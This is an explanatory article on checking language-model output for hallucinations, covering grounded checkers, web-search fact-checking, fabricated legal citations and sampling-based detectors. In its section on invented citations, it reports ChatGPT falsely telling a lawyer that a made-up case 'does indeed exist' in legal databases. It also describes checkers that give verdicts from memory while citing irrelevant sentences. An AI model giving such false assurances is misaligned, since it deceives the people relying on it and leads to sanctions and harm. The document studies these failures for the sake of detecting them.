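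General judges can explain a verdict by naming the detail they object to and quoting the passage that contradicts it. MiniCheck produces only a score, so a reviewer has to find the error in a flagged claim alone. ThinknCheck gives a short explanation and costs only as much to run as a small model, and GauntletScore stores the answers behind each verdict. These explanations help a reviewer, but a model can write a plausible reason for a verdict it reached in some other way.

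### Summaries on which checkers disagree

Checkers did much worse in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which tested twelve of them, including versions of HHEM, MiniCheck and GPT-4, on summaries by ten language models. Balanced accuracies ranged from 45% to 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Bao and colleagues wanted to spend their annotators' time on difficult cases, so they did not use a typical sample of summaries. They ran five popular checkers on the summaries behind Vectara's leaderboard and kept the articles on which the checkers disagreed most often, each with at least seven disputed summaries out of ten. Some of the articles were also meant to cause mistakes, such as passages that mixed facts about two people in the same profession.

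This selection almost guarantees low scores for the five checkers involved. If three of them flag a summary and two pass it, either 60% or 40% of their verdicts are right. MiniCheck was not used in the selection, but its three versions still scored only 51% to 55%, so the summaries were hard for other checkers too. We can infer little from these scores about accuracy on ordinary summaries, many of which are obviously right or wrong.

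The summaries were hard for people to judge too. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled the 660 summaries in the final benchmark. At first, their agreement was in some cases no better than chance, and it rose only after they discussed their differences. They used separate labels for "benign" additions, which the article did not support but which were true or reasonable, and for "questionable" cases. Bao and colleagues counted benign additions as acceptable when they scored the checkers, so a checker lost points if it flagged everything the article did not support.

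Tamber and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on FaithBench, later left out the benign and questionable summaries. On the clearer cases that remained, the best unaided judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached a balanced accuracy of 69%. This rose to 84% when they gave the judge help through a method called FaithJudge.

Each article in FaithBench has ten summaries, all annotated by humans. When o3-mini judged one summary, it also received the other nine, along with the annotators' marks on unsupported phrases, references to the relevant passages in the article, and the labels. It did not receive the annotations for the summary it was judging. With this help, it flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones.

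A new document won't come with nine annotated summaries. Models also tend to make similar mistakes, so the annotations may already have identified the error that the judge had to find. FaithJudge therefore suits a leaderboard, where new models summarise the same articles and the annotations can be reused. Its 84% doesn't show how well o3-mini would check a summary of an unfamiliar document.

The result suggests that part of the difficulty is knowing what to look for. As Tamber and colleagues gave the judge more annotated examples, it caught more of the errors, with only a slight rise in false alarms. An organisation that summarises the same kind of document every day could try showing its checker corrected examples of earlier summaries, but these would come from other documents and may well help less than examples from the same document.

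### Whether the verdict rests on the document

A checker can reach the right verdict without using the document. If it learned in training that Paris is the capital of France, it may pass that claim whether or not the document mentions it. An accuracy score doesn't show whether the checker used the document, because the verdict is right either way.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested whether a model relies on the supplied document by removing the evidence it cited. The model read a claim and a document, gave a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information) and cited the sentences behind it. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked the model to check the claim again, repeating the deletion for four rounds. A model that relied on the document should switch to "not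 enough information" once the evidence was gone.

Many verdicts did not change. One model had correctly found support for the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the supporting sentence was deleted, the model gave the same verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence. The table gives results on FEVER, a collection of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. The last two columns show how much of its original accuracy a model kept after the deletions, so lower figures are better.

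| Model | Accuracy with the full document | Accuracy kept after one deletion | Accuracy kept after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary training on FEVER | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with REAL training | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The model with ordinary training had excellent accuracy, but it gave nearly all the same answers without the evidence. This is partly because its training examples always came with their evidence, so it never had a chance to learn when "not enough information" was the right answer.

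Deng and colleagues' own training method, REAL, presents each claim twice, once with the full document and the correct verdict, and once with the supporting sentences removed and "not enough information" as the correct answer. This removed almost all of the problem on FEVER with almost no loss of accuracy. On a collection of claims about climate, however, the REAL model got 75% right with the full evidence, while the model with ordinary training got 84%.

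A verdict that stays the same after one deletion does not prove that the model relied on memory. The document may support the claim in more than one place, or the model may have cited the wrong sentence the first time. These explanations are less likely when the verdict stays the same through four rounds. Deng and colleagues also compared each model's internal activity with its activity when it judged a claim without any document. On three of the four collections they tested, the two became more similar in the ordinary Llama model as evidence was removed, which is consistent with the model falling back on memory. All the models tested were small or inexpensive, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

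The same weakness probably explains why true details absent from the source were the errors that each of the four models in Peisakhovsky and colleagues' test missed most often. For example, a summary might name the asteroid Ryugu when the article mentioned only an asteroid. Annotators then replaced the true details with similar but false ones, such as the name of a different asteroid. The document contained neither version, but the models caught 88% of the false details because they were checking whether details were true rather than whether they came from the document.

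This habit does little harm to a reader who only wants to avoid falsehoods, as long as the model's memory is right. It matters more in a summary of a medical record or a contract, where even a true addition is an error. The problem should be less common with private documents, since a model probably remembers nothing about them, but both studies used public material such as Wikipedia and news, so they didn't test this.

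### Finding the evidence and the error

A checker has to find the relevant evidence before judging it. *PROBE* (Zhang, Belcak and colleagues, 2026) tested four stages of a check separately: splitting the text into claims, finding the relevant evidence in the source, judging it, and locating the error. Its 12,000 cases came from summaries, answers to questions and texts rewritten in another style. Language models had the most trouble finding the evidence, and further training on examples improved this considerably. SummaC avoided the difficulty by scoring every sentence in the document, which takes little compute with a small NLI model but a lot with a large one.

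Zhang and colleagues also report that all the models did much better when they went through the stages than when they gave a verdict in one step. Peisakhovsky and colleagues, however, found that models located errors slightly better when they reasoned freely about the whole summary (an average F1 score of 0.60) than when they split it into facts and checked each one (0.55). Their staged method had no separate search for evidence, which may explain the disagreement.

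Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested, found only 67% of the errors, and about a third of the errors it reported were not real. Many of the four models' false reports concerned facts that followed from the source but did not appear there word for word. Telling an LLM judge to list every error may improve detection. With that instruction, the models recognised more of the faulty summaries than when asked only whether the summary was consistent, although they also raised more false alarms. Having to list errors may make a judge read more carefully.

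### When the document is wrong

Checking a claim against a document cannot catch a false statement in the document itself, such as a misprint in a press release, a claim in a forged letter or a result from a retracted study.

Better grounding does not help when the source itself is wrong. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell. By their definition, a summary of it that calls water odourless is a hallucination, because it departs from its source. A checker that relied partly on memory might catch the false passage, but it would also reject faithful summaries whenever its memory was wrong or out of date, and the user could not tell which had happened. It is safer to check separately whether the summary matches the press release and whether the press release matches independent evidence, such as a registry of clinical trials.

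## Looking up evidence when no document is supplied

When nobody supplies a document, the checker has to look for evidence itself, so its verdict depends on the search as well as on how well it reads. For example, it can use a clinical trial registry to catch a misprint in a press release only if it finds the right entry.

### From a claim to a verdict

A typical system writes search queries for the claim, retrieves pages, selects the relevant ones, and gives one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough evidence. In an invented example, an architect's biography contains the fabricated claim "Tomas Reed won the Halden Prize in 1998". Reed was shortlisted in 1996, but another architect won in 1998.

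Suppose a model falsely claims that Reed won the Halden Prize in 1998. Searching for the claim itself, the obvious query, tends to return pages that mention Reed, the prize and 1998 together, including any that repeat the error. A search for "Halden Prize winners" could find the list that refutes the claim, which the first search might miss because the list may not mention Reed.

A good query can still fail to find the evidence. The list may be in a scanned yearbook that no search engine has indexed, and the search may instead return pages about a swimmer called Tomas Reed or a Halden Prize for fiction. Systems that read only the top few results, to save time and money, are more likely to miss the evidence.

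The checker then has to judge what it found. A page about the 1996 shortlist mentions Reed and the prize but contains nothing about 1998, and a careless checker will count it as support because so many words match. A profile from 1997 that doesn't mention the prize isn't evidence against the claim, since it predates the award.

The checker can reach the wrong verdict even when it finds the right page. A list of winners that names another architect for 1998 refutes the claim only if the prize has one winner a year. If the search finds nothing useful, the checker should answer "not enough evidence", but models often answer from memory instead, as Deng and colleagues found when they deleted the evidence from supplied documents.

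### What the right evidence is worth

An experiment with questions about scientists suggests how well a checker could do if its search never failed. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to write the 2,925 questions of a test called Scientist QA. Each question describes a scientist in terms that broadly fit two similar people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. Their example is a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and a model may pick Einstein because relativity is so closely associated with him.

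Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek received only the two names and the description. They chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. They often made these errors even though they could recall the relevant facts. In 61% of the cases it got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a low reasoning setting correctly answered two separate questions about the deciding fact. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no mistakes, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

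The researchers then tried to detect the errors that a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, made on these questions.

| Detector | What it had to go on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncertainty detectors | Signs of doubt in the model's answers | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| Three detectors that read the model's internal activity | The activity behind the answer | 0.57 to 0.66 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided | Full scientist profiles | 0.81 |
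| MiniCheck, contrastive | Full scientist profiles | 0.987 |

The uncertainty detectors did little better than guessing because the model was often confident when it was wrong. MiniCheck, the small document checker, received the profiles behind the questions, while the uncertainty detectors received no evidence, so the last row doesn't show that MiniCheck is a better method. It can't run without a document to compare the answer with. The larger models nearly stopped making mistakes themselves once they had the profiles, so most competent readers would probably do well with the profiles too. Hu, Tong and colleagues also warn against treating the figures as a comparison on equal terms.

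The gap between the two MiniCheck rows does come from method, since both versions had the profiles. The description was meant to fit both scientists, so comparing the candidates is probably more informative than scoring one of them. Comparison also helps in a search, where a checker can weigh Reed against the alternatives if it asks who won the Halden Prize in 1998, but not if it asks only whether Reed won.

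A score of 0.987 is therefore close to a ceiling for this kind of check. A checker that has to find the profiles will sometimes retrieve the wrong scientist's profile or find none.

### A small model with a search engine

Putta, Devasier and Li (2025), in *ClaimCheck*, tested a complete search pipeline built around Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The model writes Google queries, summarises each article separately and discards the unhelpful ones. It then combines the summaries into one analysis, searches again if there is a gap, and gives a verdict with an explanation. Checking a claim takes 79 seconds on a gaming graphics card.

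The test used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Besides the usual three verdicts, AVeriTeC has a fourth for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

| System | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | None | 53.2% |
| "Refuted" for every claim | None | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o with web search | Web pages of any date | 74.6% |
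| HerO, with a 70-billion-parameter model | A stored collection of articles | 75.2% |
| ClaimCheck, with Qwen3-4B | Web pages older than the claim | 76.4% |

Search improved the small model's accuracy by 24 points. Without evidence, both models were less accurate than a rule that calls every claim false, which would be right 61% of the time. ClaimCheck's lead over HerO is too small to mean much, because the margin of error on 500 claims is almost 4 points either way. But a small model with good evidence matched much larger ones here and did far better than a large model with no evidence.

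A fair test needs the date limit because a checker that can read pages published after the claim may find the fact-check that supplied the correct answer. Putta and colleagues say this often happened with GPT-4o, whose search tool they couldn't restrict. In ordinary use, a checker has no reason to ignore a good fact-check, but a score that depends on finding one is little evidence of how the checker would perform on claims that nobody has investigated.

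Fact-checkers choose claims that many people have heard and written about, so there is usually evidence to find. Most fabrications have no such coverage. If a model invents a prize for an obscure architect, there will be no articles refuting it. ClaimCheck's accuracy could be considerably lower on such claims, and its single accuracy figure doesn't separate the false claims it accepted from those it failed to resolve.

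Putta and colleagues also tested the model on 100 claims with its written reasoning switched off one stage at a time. Accuracy fell from 75% to 65% when the model gave its final verdict without reasoning, and to 66% when it summarised articles without reasoning. Switching off reasoning lowered accuracy less when the model wrote queries (71%) or combined the evidence (72%), and on so few claims, a difference of three or four points could be chance. The larger drops suggest that, at least for a small model, written reasoning helps more with reading the evidence than with writing the queries.

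### Search-based graders at the AI companies

AI companies use similar checkers to measure how often their own models are wrong. An early example was SAFE, the 2024 Google DeepMind system that Song and colleagues criticised for how it split answers into claims. SAFE searched Google for each claim and judged whether the results supported it. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. Its developers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76.

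That result is less impressive than it sounds. The FActScore project had told its annotators, who were crowd workers, to judge claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, and so could the developers when they settled the disagreements. Part of SAFE's advantage therefore came from having more evidence, as with the scientist profiles. If the 100 cases were typical, SAFE was also wrong on 24% of the disputed claims, which made up 28% of the total. That is nearly 7% of all claims, not counting any that both SAFE and the annotators got wrong.

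OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, describes a grader of this type, a model with web access that looked for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT's users. People independently judged the same claims and agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, but OpenAI gave no figure.

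In another test, OpenAI took questions from two public collections and used its earlier model o3 to grade the answers. One instance of o3 listed the factual claims in an answer. Another received the claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the whole answer, then looked up each claim and marked it true, false or unsure.

With 75% agreement, either the grader or the people were wrong on at least a quarter of the claims. That should worry a user deciding how much of a particular answer to believe. When models are compared, grading errors can also make the difference between them look smaller. Suppose a grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. A model with 3% false claims would get a measured error rate of 7.3%, and a model with 1% would get 5.8%. The better model makes a third as many errors, but its measured rate is only about a fifth lower.

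Such false alarms make both models look worse and the gap between them smaller. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version had a 65% lower rate of false claims than o3 on the typical prompts, a difference that is hard to explain by random false alarms. A grader might still favour one model systematically, for instance if the newer model's errors are harder to look up. The grader here was o3, which may also make the same mistakes as the models it graded, itself and its successor.

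### When a search finds nothing

How much an empty result should count against a claim depends on how often the search also comes up empty for true claims. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the share of fabrications for which the search finds nothing, and *n* the share of sound claims for which it finds nothing, then:

- chance that a claim with an empty result is a fabrication = *mb* / (*mb* + *n*(1 − *b*))

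Suppose a checker runs an ordinary web search on each of 10,000 claims, 500 of them fabricated, and finds no evidence for 40% of the fabrications and 10% of the sound claims. That leaves 200 fabrications and 950 sound claims without evidence, so about 17% of this group is fabricated. This is well above the 5% among all claims, so a reviewer might well start with this group. But a checker that labeled the whole group refuted would be wrong about five times out of six.

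A nearly complete registry changes the result. If it has no entry for 99% of invented items and 1% of real ones, 495 fabrications and 95 sound claims will have no match, so 84% of the unmatched claims are false. A registry may be complete for only some kinds of items. A foreign doctor's absence from a national list of doctors is not evidence of fabrication, even if the list is complete for its own country.

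A checker should therefore report "not found" separately from "refuted" and list the places it searched, so that a reader can judge whether the item should have been there.

### Invented citations

Fabricated citations are the easiest fabrications to check because each refers to a specific published item, and libraries, publishers and courts keep lists of those. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs a free tool that matches legal citations against more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that the tool shows whether a case exists but not whether it supports the lawyer's point. Checking for support still requires a careful reading of the case.

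The best-known example of invented citations comes from Roberto Mata's lawsuit against an airline over a knee injury on a flight. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a document that relied on several court decisions made up by ChatGPT, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the document, testified that he had looked up *Varghese* and couldn't find it. When the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases either, he thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to get.

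Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two leading legal databases. Schwartz first said this reply had misled him, but later said he had asked only after the court demanded an explanation, when he already suspected the answer would be false. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith and imposed sanctions. On either account, the reply was worthless as a check because it came from the program that had invented the case, apparently without looking it up.

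The failed searches were much better evidence, though some were stronger than others. The law firm's usual research service had limited access to federal cases, so failing to find a federal decision there meant little. A failed search meant more on a free website that displays any reported decision from its citation, because its coverage is closer to complete. The strongest evidence came from the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese*, who confirmed that the decision was not authentic and that nobody of that name had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

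Invented citations often contain real parts, so a lookup has to check that all the parts belong to the same case. The docket number given for *Varghese* belonged to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the volume and page belonged to a third case. Another citation, to *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, had the name of a real Supreme Court decision but the wrong court, year and volume. A search for the name alone would have found that decision, and a search for the volume and page alone would have found a different case.

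### Real cases that don't say what the brief says

Looking up whether the cited cases exist would have missed most of the fabrications in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, an employment dispute that the California Court of Appeal decided in 2025. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated, but most of the cases were real. One quotation included the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics", although the real case contains neither "frivolous" nor "tactics".

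The lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the court that he wrote the first drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He admitted that he hadn't read the enhanced briefs before filing them. The court fined him $10,000. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* identifies the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok, and concludes that AI cannot verify AI.

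Mixon, the court's managing attorney, is right about what happened but draws too broad a conclusion. The opinion doesn't record what Mostafavi asked the other models to do, or whether they could look up the cases. If the models had only the brief, they couldn't compare the quotations with the originals. They could judge only whether the quotations sounded right, and the fabricated ones did. A simple program with the text of the cases would have found most of the fabricated quotations by searching for the exact words.

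Citations therefore raise several questions, each needing different evidence:

| Question | How to answer it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the name, court, year and number together | *Varghese*, in *Mata* |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Search the text of the case for the exact words | 21 of 23 quotations in *Noland* |
| Does it support the point? | Read the relevant part | A case in *Noland* about "summary judgment" that never mentions it |
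| Is it still good law? | Use a citator, a service that tracks later decisions | A real case that a higher court has overturned |

A program can check almost mechanically whether a cited case exists and whether the quoted wording appears in it. Checking whether the case supports the point is an entailment task, as with any supplied document, but court decisions are long and often describe arguments that the court later rejects. A model may find the right words in the losing side's argument and mistake them for the court's view.

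A model can retrieve real cases and still misread them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools built on retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those tools answer questions rather than check claims, but both tasks depend on finding sources and reading them correctly.

### Courts respond

Charlotin's database of court cases had grown to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 so far and would reach about 200 at the same pace, though more cases may turn up later. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is not large, all things considered.

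The count is a lower limit on the number of filings with fabrications, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. Courts and opponents are less likely to notice a misused real case than an invented one, so the fall in the count may partly reflect a shift towards subtler errors. Hicks cites tests in which briefs written by even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, or gave up arguments the client needed.

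Courts have begun to add verification to their rules. Hobbs and Hinson report that in September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed requiring a human to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. UNC Law Library describes a change to one state's rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". The *Noland* court went further and told lawyers to read every authority they cite. A lookup tool can quickly find invented cases, but the lawyer is still responsible for checking what the real ones say.

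### Outdated and copied evidence

A search can also return evidence that is genuine but out of date. A checker that ignores dates may reject the correct name of a company's current chief executive because an old press release names a previous one. A court decision stays in the registry after a higher court overturns it. Test answers can also become outdated, and Hu, Tong and colleagues warn that some of theirs may become wrong as scientists change jobs or receive new honours. A checker should compare the date of the evidence with the time the claim is about, and look for later events that might have changed the facts.

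Web pages that copy one another are hard to notice. If several websites repeat the same mistaken biography, a checker that counts pages will treat them as independent confirmation. Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and a page is three times as likely to support a true claim as a false one. Three independent supporting pages raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If two of the pages copied the third, the checker has only one piece of evidence, and the probability is 75%.

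The original that a checker looks up may itself be AI output. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes a newspaper report that a senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. According to the report, the Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response produced during an internet search. Anyone who treats such a response as a search result is checking one model's text against another's. In a more extreme example from *Mata*, the lawyers submitted the supposed text of *Varghese* when the judge asked for the decision, and that text supported its reasoning with citations to further cases that didn't exist. Another invented decision cited itself as precedent.

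To avoid counting copies as separate evidence, a checker has to trace pages to their origin, for example by comparing wording and dates and following links. GauntletScore gives more weight to better sources and counts evidence with a shared origin only once. But Hobbs and Hinson switched off its web search for the benchmark and did not test how well it recognises copied pages.

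## Asking the generator again and comparing its answers

A checker with no document and no useful search results can still ask the generator the same question several more times. If the generator learned a fact in training, it should repeat that fact each time, while guesses should vary.

Answers vary because a language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program that runs the model usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. When a setting called temperature is zero, the program always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely words more often. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives two unfinished sentences as an example. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model puts most of the probability on "footballer", because Messi appears so often in its training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about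 equally likely, so repeated runs produce different ones.

Suppose a generator writes that the architect Tomas Reed won the Halden Prize in 1998. If it learned nothing about the prize in training, it may give the year as 1994 when asked again and 2003 the time after that.

The checker only has to compare the generator's answers. A small natural language inference (NLI) model can recognise that "Reed won in 1998" conflicts with "Reed won in 1994", because this requires no knowledge of Reed or the prize. However, the answers can still be false when they all agree.

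### Scoring each sentence against new samples

SelfCheckGPT, a method from Manakul and colleagues, checks an answer by having the generator produce 20 more from the same prompt at a temperature of 1. It then compares each sentence of the original answer with every new sample.

In one variant an NLI model makes the comparison, with the sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. If *z*ₑ and *z*꜀ are the model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction, then:

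- chance that one sample contradicts the sentence = exp(*z*꜀) / (exp(*z*ₑ) + exp(*z*꜀))
- score for the sentence = the average of this chance over all the samples

If 14 of the 20 samples each contradict Reed's 1998 prize with probability 0.9 and the other six with probability 0.1, the sentence scores 0.66. The formula leaves out the third NLI verdict, "neither". When a sample never mentions the prize, its score depends on which of the other two verdicts is more probable, but both probabilities are small and the difference may mean very little.

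In another variant, an LLM judges whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, so a sample that doesn't mention the prize counts against the claim.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, then a leading model. Annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences inaccurate, including the 40% they judged entirely made up. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. Unlike AUROC, this measure has a chance level that depends on how common the target is, as the first row shows.

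| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Finding made-up sentences in partly sound passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0 | 27.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average word probabilities | 83.2 | 54.0 | 38.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an NLI model | 92.5 | 66.1 | 45.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an LLM judge | 93.4 | 67.1 | 53.2 |
| LLM judge with a Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | 93.6 | 73.1 | 65.3 |

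Random guessing scores 73 when nearly three-quarters of the sentences are wrong, so a score of 93 is less impressive than it looks. The last column is closer to an editor's task of finding the invented sentences in a partly accurate text. On that measure, checking against the samples scored well below checking against even a single paragraph of real evidence. Current models also make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did on these passages, so a good score on this test is weak evidence of how many false alarms the method would raise today.

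Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. With an LLM judge, the correlation between the method's scores for whole passages and the human ratings was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with twenty.

### Semantic entropy

Two answers can differ in wording and still agree. A measure based on wording alone would treat "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three answers and report that the model was unsure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how far the answers spread over different meanings. Their method has three steps:

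1. Ask the generator the same question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Each new answer joins an existing group if it and the group's first member entail each other, given the question. Otherwise it starts a new group.
3. Compute the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of the answers in each group.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because "Reed won the Halden Prize in 1998" entails "Reed won the Halden Prize", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one.

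Suppose the question is when Reed won the prize, and the generator answers 1998 six times, 1996 three times and 1994 once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so *H* = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. If all ten answers are 1998, the only share is 1, and *H* = 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. The user chooses a threshold and distrusts the generator when *H* is above it.

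The score applies to the question, not to any single answer. In the example, it is 0.90 whether the generator originally gave the user 1998 or 1994.

This is the simpler of two versions. The other weights each answer by the probability the generator gave it, a number that many commercial services don't provide. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

Their main test used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school arithmetic. They took 400 questions from each set and withheld any source passages, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. GPT-4 decided whether each model's main answer, produced at a low temperature, matched the reference answer.

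Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy based on wording and a small classifier trained on the generator's internal activity each reached 0.69. A method that showed the generator its own alternative answers and asked whether the main one was true reached 0.70.

The grouping step can cause false alarms. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer.

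Long texts need another step, because a generator that writes a paragraph again may choose different facts, so the two versions can differ without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, then split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers averaged the entropies. Writing good questions was the hardest part, and weak questions caused most of the method's errors.

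Semantic entropy still separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It therefore captured information about GPT-4's uncertainty that its direct answers did not.

### Errors that come back every time

Farquhar and colleagues built the method to find confabulations, which they define as wrong and arbitrary answers. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right variant on one run and a similar, wrong one on the next. However, a model that has learned a common misconception gives the same wrong answer on every run, and Farquhar warned in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that "if an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that".

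Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more at 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. The test for self-consistency is strict, because an answer that the model gives 95% of the time would appear in all 15 samples only 46% of the time (0.95^15).

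In nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of inconsistent errors on science questions and trivia fell sharply as model size increased. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Resampling can catch a smaller share of a better model's mistakes. Suppose a small model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and a large one gets 60 wrong, and each gives the same wrong answer every time on 30 questions. A check that flags every disagreement would catch 170 of the small model's errors (85%) but only 30 of the large model's (50%).

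Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each detector twice, once when all the wrong answers were inconsistent errors and once when all were self-consistent errors. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two sets of questions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is wrong. The team trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other.

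| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the generator whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the generator | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on the generator and a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The sharp drop in the first row follows largely from how self-consistent errors are defined. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the samples agreed, so the errors' semantic entropy is bound to be close to zero. Most values are below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little and therefore look more suspect than these errors.

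All the other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors. Since none of them compares samples, their results are better evidence that these errors are hard to find. Even from the generator's internal activity, these errors were harder to tell apart from correct answers.

A good overall score can hide this weakness. When a set contains both types of error, its AUROC is the average of the two types' scores, weighted by their frequency. Semantic entropy averaged 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, so it would score about 0.80 if a fifth of a model's errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. An overall result like the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported could come from a method that works very well on most errors and not at all on the rest.

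### Reading a second model's internal activity

Models often differ in which wrong answers they repeat. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer on only 9.6%. This result covers one pair of models, and the larger one probably makes fewer mistakes overall. The figure also excludes questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time.

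Tan and colleagues used this difference to build what they call a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and the generator's answer but writes nothing. A probe trained on the verifier's internal activity produces an error score, which the method combines with the score from a probe on the generator:

- combined score = (1 − λ) × generator's score + λ × verifier's score

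The weight λ is the value between 0 and 1 that works best on a separate set of examples. When probes were tested on the question set they were not trained on, adding the verifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83. It also improved detection of inconsistent errors.

How much a verifier helped depended on which model was used. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, a probe on the generator alone scored 0.825 when trained on the same set of questions. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised the score to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the model family. Adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879, slightly more than adding a 72-billion-parameter model from the generator's own family did.

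The probe on the large Llama model reached 0.874 by itself, so the generator's internal activity added almost nothing. An open verifier could therefore be useful for checking commercial models, whose internal activity users can't see, because it needs only the text of the question and the answer. Someone would still have to collect the commercial model's answers and label them as right or wrong to train the probe. Tan and colleagues also tested only open generators.

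### Confident errors after post-training

Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which only continues text. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Huang, Li and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) that post-training makes models much more confident in their mistakes.

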